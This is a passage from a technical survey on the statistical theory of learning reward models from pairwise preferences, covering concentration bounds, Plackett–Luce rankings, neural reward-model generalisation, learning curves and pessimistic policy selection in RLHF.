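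Faury and colleagues write κ for $1/\gamma$ and show that it can be large. If a user clicks on an advertisement with probability one in a thousand, κ is about 1,000. Earlier guarantees for logistic bandits grew in proportion to κ. Their inequality bounds the noise in the norm of $(nH+\lambda I)^{-1}$. For a planned number of rounds $T$ and λ of order $d\ln T$, the bound is of order $\sqrt{d\ln T}$ and does not depend on κ. The resulting error in the weights grows with $\sqrt\kappa$ instead of κ, which confirms that the scaling from the large-sample calculation also holds for finite data and adaptive choices.

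Bounding the weights from the gradient adds another factor, because the slope of the logistic curve may be smaller between the fitted and true weights than at the true weights. Since $|\sigma''| \le \sigma'$, the slope shrinks by at most a factor $e^s$ over a distance $s$, so its average over that distance is at least the slope at the true weights divided by $1+s$. Two gaps within $R$ of zero are at most $2R$ apart, so the error bound grows by a factor $1+2R$ and the number of labels needed by a factor $(1+2R)^2$.

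This factor can cancel the improvement. At range 3, the number of labels needed is proportional to $1/\gamma^2 = 490$ under the simple analysis and to $(1+2R)^2/\gamma \approx 1{,}080$ under the sharper one. Ignoring other constants, the simple analysis requires fewer labels at ranges between about 0.5 and 4.6, and the sharper one requires fewer outside that interval.

A wide range of reward gaps matters less for predicting labels than for estimating the gaps themselves. Faury and colleagues also bound the error in the predicted win probability, and the main term of that bound does not contain κ. A large error in the gap barely changes the probability where the logistic curve is flat. A reward model can therefore predict held-out labels accurately even if its scores on lopsided pairs are far off.

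### Confidence sets built from the likelihood

Lee, Yun and Jun (2024), in *A Unified Confidence Sequence for Generalized Linear Models, with Applications to Bandits*, remove the dependence on $R$ from everything except a logarithm. A confidence sequence is a set of plausible weights that a researcher updates after each label, built so that with probability at least $1-\delta$ it always contains the truth. Lee and colleagues keep every weight vector whose total loss is close to the best:

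$$\mathcal L(\theta) - \mathcal L(\hat\theta) \le \ln\frac1\delta + d\ln\frac1c + 2SKc.$$

Here $\mathcal L = n\ell$ is the total loss, $S$ is the largest allowed length of θ, and $K$ limits how fast the total loss can change as the weights move. The inequality holds for any $c$ between 0 and 1. With the best $c$, the right-hand side is at most $\ln(1/\delta) + d\ln(2eSK/d)$ whenever $2SK$ is at least $d$.

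They derive this with tools from PAC-Bayesian theory, which studies averages over many possible models. A more direct argument gives the same threshold. For any fixed θ, consider the likelihood ratio

$$M(\theta) = e^{\mathcal L(\theta^\star) - \mathcal L(\theta)},$$

the probability of the observed labels under θ divided by their probability under the truth. It starts at 1, and its expected value never changes, because each new factor averages to the sum of the two label probabilities under θ, which is 1. The same is true of the average of $M(\theta)$ over all allowed weights. By Ville's inequality, the chance that this average ever reaches $1/\delta$ is at most δ.

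Now shrink the set of allowed weights towards the estimate by a factor $c$. The shrunken set has a share $c^d$ of the original volume, and every point in it lies within $2Sc$ of the estimate. The loss there is at most $\mathcal L(\hat\theta) + 2SKc$. This small region alone makes the average at least

$$c^d\, e^{\mathcal L(\theta^\star) - \mathcal L(\hat\theta) - 2SKc}.$$

As long as the average stays below $1/\delta$, taking logarithms gives the inequality above with $\theta = \theta^\star$, so the true parameter $\theta^\star$ is in the set.

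The threshold for Lee and colleagues' likelihood set contains $\ln(1/\delta)$, whereas the best earlier threshold for binary labels contained $S\ln(1/\delta)$. They also give an ellipsoid that contains the set and is easier to work with, but using it brings back a factor of $\sqrt{1+S}$ in the error. In their simulations of logistic bandits, with two features, 10,000 rounds and values of $S$ from 4 to 10, the algorithm that used the likelihood set directly did better than the one that used the ellipsoid in all four settings.

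The next table compares the bounds on the same scale, with explicit constants, for 10 features, 1,000 labels, δ = 0.05 and feature differences of length at most 1, so that $S = R$ and $K \le n$. The last column is the large-sample error that a fixed design would exceed 5% of the time if every compared pair had the largest allowed gap.

| Score range R | Lemma 3.1 with its constants | Ellipsoid of Lee and colleagues | Large-sample error |
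|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 1.2 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 3.7 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 25 | 12 | 1.7 |

The two guarantees are about equal at range 3, and the newer one is half as large at range 5. Unlike Lemma 3.1, the newer one also holds for adaptive choices and at every sample size. Both guarantees are several times larger than the error a developer would typically see. The figure of 1.7 is rough, because at a gap of 5 only about seven of the 1,000 labels would favour the worse response, too few for a large-sample formula to be reliable.

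Later work has mostly kept the likelihood set but computed its width differently. *Confidence Sequences for Generalized Linear Models via Regret Analysis* (2025) derives the width from regret, the extra loss of a sequential prediction method compared with the best fixed weights in hindsight. *Learning What to Recommend* (2026) proves that every weight vector in its likelihood-based set for logistic bandits is close to the true weights in the norm defined by the information per label. *Conversational Generalized Linear Bandits with Hybrid Feedback* (2026) still builds on Lee and colleagues' construction to learn a user's preferences from several kinds of answer.

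*Best Arm Identification in Generalized Linear Bandits via Hybrid Feedback* (2026) applies their theorem to pairwise comparisons. Two feature vectors of length at most 1 can differ by a vector of length 2, so the limit $K$ doubles for comparison labels. Lemma 3.1 leaves this doubling out of its γ, where the 2 would appear in an exponent. The doubling has a much smaller effect here, because it adds at most $d\ln 2$ to the threshold, or about 7 for ten features.

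All these thresholds grow with the number of features, $d$. *Neural Logistic Bandits* (2025) and *Bernstein-type dimension-free concentration for self-normalised martingales* (2025) replace $d$ with a quantity that depends on how many directions the data occupy. This can make the bound far smaller when a reward model has thousands of features but its feature differences vary mainly in a few dozen directions.

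### Rankings of several responses

Annotators sometimes rank $K$ responses to a prompt instead of comparing two. The standard model for this is the Plackett–Luce model, which applies Luce's choice rule repeatedly. The annotator picks the best response from the full menu, then the best of those that remain, and so on. If $r_1, \dots, r_K$ are the scores in the order of the ranking, its probability is

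$$\prod_{j=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{r_j}}{e^{r_j} + e^{r_{j+1}} + \dots + e^{r_K}}.$$

With two responses, this is the Bradley–Terry model. A developer can maximise this likelihood directly, or split each ranking of $K$ responses into its $K(K-1)/2$ pairs and fit the pairwise loss, treating the pairs as separate labels. OpenAI used the pairwise method for InstructGPT, an early language model trained with RLHF.

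Zhu and colleagues prove error bounds for both methods, with $n$ as the number of rankings. The bound for split pairs has the same form as Lemma 3.1. The bound for the full likelihood has an extra factor of $K^4$ under the square root and a smaller γ, so it requires at least 256 times as many rankings to guarantee the same error when $K = 4$. The full likelihood is still the more accurate method in large samples, because maximum likelihood has the smallest possible variance there. Zhu and colleagues attribute the extra factor to a loose analysis. In their simulations with three features and up to 500 rankings, the full likelihood had a smaller error than splitting, and its advantage was larger for nine responses than for four.

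For equally good responses, we can calculate the difference exactly. Picking the best of $m$ remaining responses carries as much information as $2(1-1/m)$ independent pairwise labels spread evenly over all the pairs. Adding this up over the steps of a ranking gives a total of

$$2\left(K - 1 - \tfrac12 - \tfrac13 - \dots - \tfrac1K\right)$$

labels. The last column of the table shows how much larger the variance of an estimated gap is when the developer splits the rankings.

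| Responses ranked | Pairs in the ranking | Equivalent independent labels | Extra variance from splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.3 | 4% |
| 4 | 6 | 3.8 | 6% |
| 9 | 36 | 12.3 | 14% |

Splitting a ranking into pairs therefore loses little information in this case. Counting the pairs as independent labels is a bigger problem. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs but only about a third as much information as 36 separate labels, because a ranking cannot contain a cycle such as A over B, B over C and C over A. A developer who puts 36 labels per ranking into the usual variance formula gets standard errors that are too small by a factor of about 1.8.

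## Neural reward models

When developers train the whole network instead of only its last layer, the scores depend nonlinearly on the weights, so the previous section's proof, which used a fixed matrix of feature differences, no longer applies. Chernoff's method still works because it uses only the probability that each candidate model assigns to each label.

### Chernoff's method on a likelihood ratio

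Suppose a developer chooses from a finite set $F$ of candidate reward models, and one of them, $r^\star$, has the true score gaps. Let $p_r(y_i)$ be the probability that candidate $r$ gives to label $i$, and $p_\star(y_i)$ the true probability. The log-likelihood ratio

$$T(r) = \sum_{i=1}^n \ln\frac{p_r(y_i)}{p_\star(y_i)}$$

is positive when $r$ fits the labels better than the truth does. The maximum-likelihood model $\hat r$ fits at least as well as every other candidate, including the truth, so $T(\hat r) \ge 0$. A bad candidate can also reach zero by luck, and the proof limits the chance of this.

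As before, we apply Markov's inequality to an exponential, this time $e^{T(r)/2}$. For a single label, the average of this exponential is

$$\sum_y p_\star(y)\sqrt{\frac{p_r(y)}{p_\star(y)}} = \sum_y\sqrt{p_r(y)\,p_\star(y)} = 1 - H^2.$$

Here $H$ is the Hellinger distance between the two predictions. For win probabilities $p$ and $q$,

$$H^2 = \tfrac12\left[(\sqrt p-\sqrt q)^2 + (\sqrt{1-p}-\sqrt{1-q})^2\right].$$

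The distance is 0 when $p=q$ and 1 when one prediction gives A probability 1 and the other gives B probability 1. Without the factor of one half in the exponent, the average would be 1 for every candidate, as with the likelihood ratio in the previous section, and the bound would not depend on the distance.

If the labels are independent, the averages multiply. Writing $H_i(r)$ for the distance on pair $i$, and using $1-x\le e^{-x}$,

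$$E\left[e^{T(r)/2}\right] \le e^{-\sum_i H_i^2(r)}.$$

Markov's inequality then shows that a given candidate satisfies $\tfrac12T(r) + \sum_i H_i^2(r) < \ln(|F|/\delta)$ except with probability $\delta/|F|$. A union bound extends this to all candidates at once. Since $T(\hat r)\ge0$, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n H_i^2(\hat r) \le \frac{\ln(|F|/\delta)}{n}.$$

This bound covers the pairs that annotators compared. If a developer draws the pairs at random, the same proof bounds the average distance on new pairs from the same source. The proof also works if the developer chooses pairs adaptively. If Ville's inequality replaces Markov's, the bound holds at every sample size, with the distances summed over the pairs the developer picked.

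### From Hellinger distance to probabilities and gaps

The squared difference between two win probabilities is at most $2H^2$. The root-mean-square error in the predicted win probability is therefore at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(|F|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

With a million candidates, 10,000 labels and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is 16.8 and the bound is 0.058. With a billion candidates, the bound would rise only to 0.069.

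Dividing this by the smallest slope, $\gamma = \sigma'(R)$, bounds the error in score gaps by a quantity proportional to $1/\gamma$, which grows roughly as $e^R$. This loses information, because Hellinger distance is more sensitive than the difference in probabilities when a probability is close to 0 or 1. Predictions of 0.99 and 0.999 differ by 0.009, but their squared Hellinger distance is nearly half that between 0.5 and 0.6.

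To keep that information, write each win probability as the squared sine of an angle between 0 and $\pi/2$. If the angles for $p$ and $q$ differ by θ, then $H^2 = 1-\cos\theta$, which is at least $4\theta^2/\pi^2$. A small change in the score gap changes the angle by $\tfrac12\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ times as much, and this factor is at least $\tfrac12\sqrt\gamma$ within the allowed range. Combining the two facts gives

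$$\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_i(\hat\Delta_i-\Delta_i)^2} \le \pi\sqrt{\frac{\ln(|F|/\delta)}{\gamma n}}.$$

For the same million candidates and 10,000 labels, the two routes give these bounds on the error in the gaps:

| Score range R | Through the probability error | Directly from Hellinger distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 8.7 | 1.6 |

The exponential factor remains, but the number of labels now grows as $1/\gamma$ instead of $1/\gamma^2$. This is the same scaling as the large-sample formula for linear models, without the extra factor of $(1+2R)^2$ from the finite-sample analysis of logistic bandits.

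### Why counting fails for large networks

A network with real-valued weights can represent infinitely many reward functions, so $\ln|F|$ is infinite. The standard approach is to use a cover, a finite set of functions such that every function in the class is within ε of one of them on every input. The covering number $N(\varepsilon)$ is the size of the smallest such set. Changing every score by at most ε changes each label's log-likelihood by at most 2ε. With $\varepsilon = 1/n$, the theorem therefore holds for the member of the cover nearest to $\hat r$, with $\ln|F|$ replaced by $\ln N(1/n) + 1$.

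For a network with $P$ weights, $\ln N(\varepsilon)$ is typically of order $P\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, because a grid with about $1/\varepsilon$ points along each weight has about $(1/\varepsilon)^P$ points in total. The bound on the squared distance is then about $(P\ln n)/n$, so it is useful only if there are many more labels than weights.

Neural reward models are far outside the range where the theorem gives a useful bound. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin et al., 2025) used 15 million comparisons, and its smallest model had 1.5 billion parameters. If each parameter is a 16-bit number, the class is finite, with $2^{24\text{ billion}}$ members. The theorem then limits the average squared Hellinger distance to about 1,100, but that distance can never exceed 1.

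The theorem is true but too demanding, because it covers every function the network could represent, including those that fit the training labels and are wrong everywhere else. Training starts from a pretrained model and usually ends close to it. The union bound can reflect this by giving likelier candidates a larger share of the failure probability. If candidate $r$ gets a share $w(r)$ and the shares sum to 1, then $\ln|F|$ becomes $\ln(1/w(\hat r))$. If the change from the pretrained model can be described in 1,000 bits, the fine-tuned model would have a squared distance of at most about 0.07 with 10,000 labels. But a developer must fix the shares before seeing the labels, and nobody has a short description of an ordinary fine-tuning run.

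### Rademacher complexity and norms

Other bounds measure how flexible a class is on the pairs in the dataset. Replace each label with a random sign $s_i$, equal to 1 or −1 with equal chance, and look for the reward model whose gaps match the signs best. The average success is the empirical Rademacher complexity:

$$\hat{\mathfrak R} = E_s\left[\sup_{r\in F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n s_i\,\bigl(r(a_i)-r(b_i)\bigr)\right].$$

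A class of reward models that can match random signs can also fit noise in real labels. Rademacher complexity measures this ability. For linear scores with weights of length at most $B$ and feature differences of length at most $X$, it is at most $BX/\sqrt n$ with $n$ labels, whatever the number of features. With $BX=3$ and 10,000 labels, the bound is 0.03. But if a network can give every training pair a gap of $R$ in the direction of its random sign, its complexity is $R$, and more labels reduce it only once there are too many for the network to memorise.

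Norm-based bounds measure a network's complexity by the size of its weights instead of their number. Peter Bartlett, Dylan Foster and Matus Telgarsky proved a well-known version in 2017, in which the main factor is the product over layers of the most that each layer can stretch its input. This product can be very large in a deep network, about a billion for thirty layers that can each at most double the length of their input. *From Approximation to Emergence* similarly warns that uniform bounds can be valid but numerically loose for models that fit their training data perfectly.

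Rademacher bounds in their basic form also have a slower rate than the Hellinger bound. They limit the excess logistic loss to order $1/\sqrt n$, and the excess loss is proportional to the squared error in the gaps. Halving the typical error in a gap therefore takes 16 times as many labels, compared with four times under the Hellinger bound.

### Smooth rewards

A third approach assumes that the true score changes smoothly with its input. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, assume that a fixed embedding turns each prompt and response into $d$ numbers between 0 and 1, and that the true score is a function of these numbers with smoothness β. Roughly, β = 2 means that the function has bounded curvature. A small network is then trained on the embeddings. Their risk is a Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted win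 probabilities, with the log-ratio capped so that one confident mistake cannot make it infinite. Apart from logarithms and the depth of the network, it shrinks as

$$n^{-\frac{(1+\alpha)\beta}{(1+\alpha)\beta+d}}.$$

The number α, between 0 and 1, describes how rarely the comparisons are lopsided. If every score gap is at most $R$ in absolute value, we can take α = 1, and the constant then includes a factor of $e^R$. The rate depends on $d$ rather than $2d$ because the same network scores both responses.

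The theorem's conditions may not hold in practice. Most of the network's weights must be zero, none may exceed 1 in absolute value, and training must come close to the best possible fit. Sun and colleagues convert the result into errors in score gaps by dividing by $p(1-p)$. This magnifies the error when scores are far apart, so they recommend comparing responses with fairly similar scores.

Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, drop the sparsity condition and bound the squared error in the scores directly, at the slower rate $n^{-\beta/(d+2\beta)}$. With α = 1, Sun and colleagues' exponent is twice as large. The table gives the factor by which the number of labels must grow to halve the squared error when β = 2, ignoring logarithmic factors.

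| Embedding dimension d | Sun and colleagues, α = 1 | Luo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 10 | 11 | 128 |
| 100 | 67 million | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ |

Language-model embeddings have thousands of dimensions, so smoothness alone can't explain why reward models learn anything from 100,000 labels. The true score must have more structure, such as depending on only a few directions in the embedding.

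Luo and colleagues also tested how network size affects accuracy, in simulations with ten-dimensional inputs and 16,384 training labels. They varied the width from 4 to 4,096 and the depth from 3 to 13, giving networks with 64 to about 20 million parameters. Accuracy rose with size up to a point and then fell, as the theory predicts, but a broad range of sizes came close to the best result, and a rule based on parameter count would have excluded much of that range.

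### Margin and connectivity

Many uses of a reward model only require it to rank responses correctly, which is easier to learn when the true gaps between scores are large. Luo and colleagues formalise this with a margin condition, which limits how often the best response is nearly tied with another. If a developer picks the response the model scores highest for each prompt, the loss in true score without this condition is at most of order the cube root of the squared estimation error. As near-ties become rarer, the exponent in this bound rises from ⅓ towards 1. In their simulations, replacing a growing share of the win probabilities with values between 0.4 and 0.6 raised the loss and made it vary more between runs.

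Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, combine the margin with the design of the comparisons. Let $k$ be any positive number. A fitted model can misorder a test pair only if the true gap is below $k$ or the error in the gap is at least $k$. By Markov's inequality, the error reaches $k$ on at most a fraction $E^2/k^2$ of test pairs, where $E^2$ is the mean squared error. The accuracy is therefore at least

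$$P(|\Delta|\ge k) - \frac{E^2}{k^2}$$

for every $k$, and the best choice gives the bound. If 90% of test pairs have a gap of at least 1 and the root-mean-square error is 0.3, the model orders at least 81% of them correctly.

Their bound on $E^2$ is proportional to the Rademacher complexity, plus a term of order $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/n}$, divided by the connectivity

$$\lambda_{\text{conn}} = \inf_{f,g}\frac{\text{mean squared difference between the gaps of } f \text{ and } g \text{ on compared pairs}}{\text{variance of } f-g \text{ over test responses to a prompt}}.$$

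The minimum is taken over all pairs of models $f$ and $g$ in the class. If two models agree on nearly every compared pair but disagree on test responses, the labels do not distinguish them and $\lambda_{\text{conn}}$ is small. For a table of scores, $\lambda_{\text{conn}}$ reduces to the second-smallest eigenvalue of the comparison graph's Laplacian, and for linear scores it is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix. A further constant depends on the largest allowed score. It includes the exponential factor in the score range because the proof has to convert excess loss into gaps.

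To test the theory on real data, Pukdee and colleagues trained four linear reward models on frozen Llama-3.1-8B embeddings, each using 10,000 pairs from a different dataset. They tested all four on the same pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions, labeled by another reward model.

| Training data | Margin of fitted model | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
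| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

Accuracy is higher on SHP, which consists of Reddit posts, than on the two safety-focused datasets, despite SHP's smaller margin. Pukdee and colleagues attribute this to its connectivity. UltraFeedback has both a large margin and fairly high connectivity. But four datasets are weak evidence, and accuracy is almost the same on the two safety datasets although their connectivity differs by a factor of four. The margins are also suspiciously large. A Bradley–Terry gap of 8.8 means odds of more than 6,000 to 1, far more agreement than annotators show. With 4,096 weights and 10,000 labels, the fit probably came close to separating the labels perfectly, which inflates the gaps.

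Their synthetic experiments isolate the two factors better. Spreading the true scores evenly, without changing their order, raised accuracy most when labels were scarce. Choosing mostly very easy or very hard rejected responses lowered both connectivity and accuracy. High connectivity did not guarantee high accuracy, which is expected because connectivity is a worst-case quantity. Increasing connectivity improved accuracy only when the margins were already large.

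### Pointwise and pairwise losses

Some datasets contain a numerical rating for every response, from a grader model or a program that checks answers. Developers often turn these ratings into training pairs. In *Pointwise or Pairwise*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) study when this helps by comparing regression on the ratings with regression on differences between ratings of responses to the same prompt. Both use squared loss, so the theorems do not cover the Bradley–Terry loss.

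Lee, Kim and colleagues model a rating as the sum of a part the reward model can learn, noise, and an arbitrary term that depends only on the prompt. For example, a grader may give high marks to every answer to an easy question. Subtracting the ratings of two answers to the same prompt cancels this term. For a finite class of reward models, the bound for pointwise regression includes twice the misspecification error, which is the smallest mean squared error that any model in the class can reach. This error does not shrink with more data, and the bound for pairwise regression does not include it. They also construct a case in which pointwise regression fails and pairwise regression succeeds.

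For linear scores, neither pointwise nor pairwise regression is always better. Pairwise regression uses subtraction, which discards the variation between prompts, and that variation is useful when the prompt term is small. Suppose that length affects the rating, but that it varies greatly between prompts and very little between responses to the same prompt. Pointwise regression can learn the effect of length from the differences between prompts, while pairwise regression has little variation in length to learn from. The choice between them is therefore a trade-off between bias from the prompt term and variance from the lost information. In Christiano and colleagues' 2017 experiments on Atari games, neither kind of training was consistently better.

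The analysis also distinguishes the number of prompts, $N_x$, from the total number of ratings, $N$. Both finite-class bounds have a term proportional to $1/N_x$, so collecting more responses to the same prompts cannot bring either bound to zero.

### The ceiling from annotator disagreement

Even the true scores cannot predict every held-out label. If A beats B with probability $p$, the best possible prediction matches a new label with probability $\max(p,1-p)$. The highest achievable accuracy is the average of this probability over the test pairs.

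Sun and colleagues calculate the share of labels that favour the better response when scores are normally distributed. The share is 67.5%, 72.5%, 77.8% or 84.3% when the variance of the score gap is 1, 2, 4 or 10, respectively. They list these variances as those of a single score, but the gap between two independent scores has twice the variance of one score, and the percentages are correct only if the listed variances are those of the gap.

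The ceiling can be estimated from how often annotators agree, which requires more than one label per pair. Two independent annotators agree on a pair with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$. If their average agreement is $a$, the ceiling lies between $a$ and $\tfrac12+\tfrac12\sqrt{2a-1}$. OpenAI reported that InstructGPT's training labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. A perfect reward model would then match between 73% and 84% of single labels.

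The test loss has a floor for the same reason. For a pair with $p=0.7$, the average logistic loss is 0.611 even for a perfect prediction. Predicting 0.64 raises the loss by only 0.008. A loss curve can therefore look flat while the errors in the predicted win probabilities are still shrinking.

### Measured learning curves

Synthetic data avoid the ceiling because researchers can compare the fitted scores with the true ones. Pukdee and colleagues trained a small two-layer network on labels generated by another network of the same design, using 16 prompts with 16 possible responses each.

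| Labels | RMS error in scores | Average error in win probability |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.242 | 0.069 |
| 512 | 0.245 | 0.069 |
| 2,048 | 0.191 | 0.054 |
| 8,192 | 0.152 | 0.043 |
| 32,768 | 0.102 | 0.029 |
| 131,072 | 0.098 | 0.028 |

Between 2,048 and 32,768 labels, the error in the scores fell by a factor of 1.9. The basic Rademacher rate predicts a factor of 2, and the Hellinger bound a factor of 4. The agreement with the Rademacher rate may be a coincidence, since the standard errors are around 10%. The curve is nearly flat at the top of the range, which can't be due to a lack of labels. With 131,072 labels, fitting 256 separate scores, one for each prompt and response, would give an average error of about 0.017 in the win probability. The remaining error probably comes from training, which the theorems assume to be almost perfect.

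In the largest study on real preferences, Wang and colleagues made 15 million pairs from votes on the question-and-answer site StackExchange, trained models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, and tracked the logistic loss on 12 test sets from other sources. On tests with deliberately flawed answers, the loss fell as a power of the number of labels for every model size. On tests with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, only the 72-billion-parameter model improved consistently. The 1.5-billion-parameter model improved on none, and the 7-billion-parameter model became worse on some. On tests of subjective preference, the loss soon levelled off or rose.

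The power laws have the shape that the smoothness theorems predict, but the theorems do not explain the other results. They assume that test pairs come from the same source as the training pairs, and under them more labels cannot make the loss worse. Wang and colleagues suspect that the forum votes and the subjective tests reward different things, such as brevity and length. Adjusting for style put the 72-billion-parameter model ahead of the 7-billion one on most subjective tests, but more training data still did not help, and the researchers leave the reason open.

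Length also affected what the models learned first. On pairs where people had chosen the longer answer, accuracy was 82% almost from the start. On pairs where they had chosen the shorter one, it started at 57% and rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of labels, so a single rate cannot describe both curves.

Wang and colleagues also trained the 72-billion-parameter model on three preference datasets, with and without first training it on the forum votes. The table gives its accuracy on human votes from Chatbot Arena and on answers to mathematics problems with known solutions.

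| Dataset | Pairs | Human votes | After forum votes | Mathematics | After forum votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 7,000 | 64.8% | 66.7% | 69.9% | 77.2% |
| UltraFeedback | 100,000 | 65.1% | 66.9% | 72.8% | 78.2% |
| RLHFlow | 800,000 | 68.1% | 68.9% | 79.4% | 83.0% |

Going from 7,000 to 800,000 pairs raised accuracy on human votes by only 3.4 points. This could reflect a ceiling not far above 69%, but we cannot tell without repeated votes on each pair. Mathematics has no such ceiling, because answers are either right or wrong, yet the share of misordered pairs fell only from 30% to 21%. An error proportional to $1/\sqrt n$ would have fallen by a factor of more than ten. This is not a clean learning curve, because the three datasets differ in content and quality as well as size. Quality alone can matter a great deal. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 76.7% on one benchmark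 after training on 800,000 pairs from StackExchange, and 59.5% after training on the same number from Reddit.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses a more controlled design, in which a single 70-billion-parameter reward model supplies all the preferences. Models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters learn from between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. A formula with a square root and a logarithm fitted the results well across model sizes, noise levels and optimisation methods. The formula describes what happens when a policy optimises the learned reward, so it is not a direct measure of estimation error. Every prompt has 300 comparisons, so the datasets cover between 2 and 1,000 prompts, and any trend with the number of comparisons is equally a trend with the number of prompts.

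## From an estimated reward to a policy

A reward model with a small average error can still lead to a bad policy, because training a policy to maximise the scores pushes it towards responses whose scores are most overestimated. Suppose a reward model scores 1,000 responses to a prompt, 990 of which have the same true reward. Annotators compared these 990 often, so their fitted scores have a standard error of 0.1. The other ten have a true reward lower by 1, and annotators rarely saw them, so their fitted scores have a standard error of 2. The root-mean-square error over all 1,000 responses is only 0.22, but about 95% of the time one of the ten worse responses has the highest fitted score.

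Accuracy on held-out labels does not reveal this problem. Zhang and Ranganath (2025) point out in *Preference learning made easy* that the trained model may hardly ever produce the pairs in a preference dataset. They prove that the only evaluation that respects both people's preferences and the frequency of each response is a form of win rate computed on the model's own outputs.

### Suboptimality and coverage

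Zhu and colleagues measure a policy by its suboptimality, the average true score it gives up compared with the best policy:

$$\mathrm{SubOpt}(\hat\pi) = E_x\bigl[r^\star(x,\pi^\star(x)) - r^\star(x,\hat\pi(x))\bigr].$$

Here $\pi(x)$ is the single response that a policy $\pi$ gives to prompt $x$. The policy $\pi^\star$ gives the response with the highest true score, and the greedy policy gives the response with the highest fitted score.

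For a linear reward model, let $\bar\phi(\pi)$ be the average feature vector of a policy's responses. The coverage coefficient is

$$c(\pi) = \|\bar\phi(\pi) - v\|_{\Sigma^{-1}},$$

where $v$ is a fixed reference vector, such as the features of a typical response. This is the multiplier $\|z\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}$ from the section on linear reward models, applied to a policy, so the error in the policy's estimated advantage over the reference is at most $c(\pi)$ times the error on the labelled pairs.

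Take one prompt and two responses with two features each, A = (1, 1) and B = (1, 0), and suppose every label compares A with B. The feature difference is (0, 1), so

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix has no inverse, so we add a small λ to its diagonal. With $v = 0$, A's coefficient is $\sqrt{1/\lambda + 1/(1+\lambda)}$, which is about 10 at λ = 0.01 and 100 at λ = 0.0001. It is this large only because the first feature's weight is unknown. A and B share that feature, so its weight cannot affect the choice between them. If $v$ is B's feature vector, the shared feature cancels and A's coefficient falls to about 1.

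If we add a response C = (0, 0) and annotators compare B with C in a share $f$ of the $n$ labels, C's coefficient measured from B is $1/\sqrt f$. The error bound for C is proportional to $1/\sqrt{fn}$, so only the $fn$ labels that compare B with C make C's score more precise.

### A greedy policy that more labels do not improve

Theorem 3.9 of Zhu and colleagues gives an extreme case of this, with a fourth response, D = (0, 1), and true weights of −1 and 0.1. A third feature, equal to zero for all four responses, lets the weights sum to zero. The true scores are −0.9 for A, −1 for B, 0 for C and 0.1 for D, so D is the best response. Annotators compare A with B $n-1$ times and B with C once.

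C is better than B by 1, but the single label comparing them favours B with probability $\sigma(-1) = 0.27$. When it does, maximum likelihood makes the first weight as large as the limit on the weights allows, about 1.36 when $n$ is large. A and B both have the first feature, so one of them gets the highest fitted score, and the greedy policy is suboptimal by at least 1.0. The other $n-1$ labels don't correct this error, because they compare A with B and the first feature cancels. The expected suboptimality therefore stays at about 0.27 as $n$ grows.

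The published bound is 0.1. The proof also requires the labels on A and B to split roughly as expected, which excludes rare datasets in which the limit on the weights forces the first weight below zero. The proof uses a lower bound of one half on the probability of such a split, which halves the bound.

### Pessimism

The greedy policy treats a score based on one label like a score based on thousands. A pessimistic policy subtracts a margin that reflects the uncertainty. The method of Zhu and colleagues starts from the concentration bound in their Lemma 3.1. Let $w$ be the right-hand side of that bound, and let Θ be the set of allowed weights θ with $\|\theta-\hat\theta\|_\Sigma \le w$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, this confidence set contains the true weights. The method scores each policy by the worst weights in the set:

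$$\hat J(\pi) = \min_{\theta\in\Theta}\theta\cdot(\bar\phi(\pi)-v) = \hat\theta\cdot(\bar\phi(\pi)-v) - w\,c(\pi).$$

The second equality ignores the limit on the length of the weights. The method then picks the policy with the highest worst-case score.

The table shows the four responses with 100,000 labels, in the case where the worse response won the single comparison between B and C. It uses $v = 0$, δ = 0.05 and a constant of 1 in the lemma.

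| Response | True score | Fitted score | Coverage coefficient | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.9 | 1.46 | 316 | −16.4 |
| B | −1.0 | 1.36 | 316 | −16.5 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.04 |

The greedy policy picks A, although the root-mean-square error on the labelled pairs is only about 0.01. The pessimistic policy picks D. With fewer than about 32,000 labels, D's margin would be larger than its fitted score, and the pessimistic policy would pick C, which loses only 0.1 in reward.

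Theorem 3.2 turns this into a general guarantee. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the pessimistic policy satisfies

$$\mathrm{SubOpt}(\hat\pi) \le 2w\,c(\pi^\star).$$

For the proof, let $J(\pi) = \theta^\star\cdot(\bar\phi(\pi)-v)$ be the true value of a policy, measured from the reference. Then

$$J(\pi^\star)-J(\hat\pi) = \bigl[J(\pi^\star)-\hat J(\pi^\star)\bigr] + \bigl[\hat J(\pi^\star)-\hat J(\hat\pi)\bigr] + \bigl[\hat J(\hat\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\bigr].$$

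The middle bracket is at most zero because $\hat\pi$ maximises $\hat J$. The last is at most zero if the true weights are in Θ, since the worst-case value over Θ is then no larger than the true value. The first bracket is the difference between the values of $\pi^\star$ under two weight vectors, each within $w$ of $\hat\theta$, so it is at most $2w\,c(\pi^\star)$.

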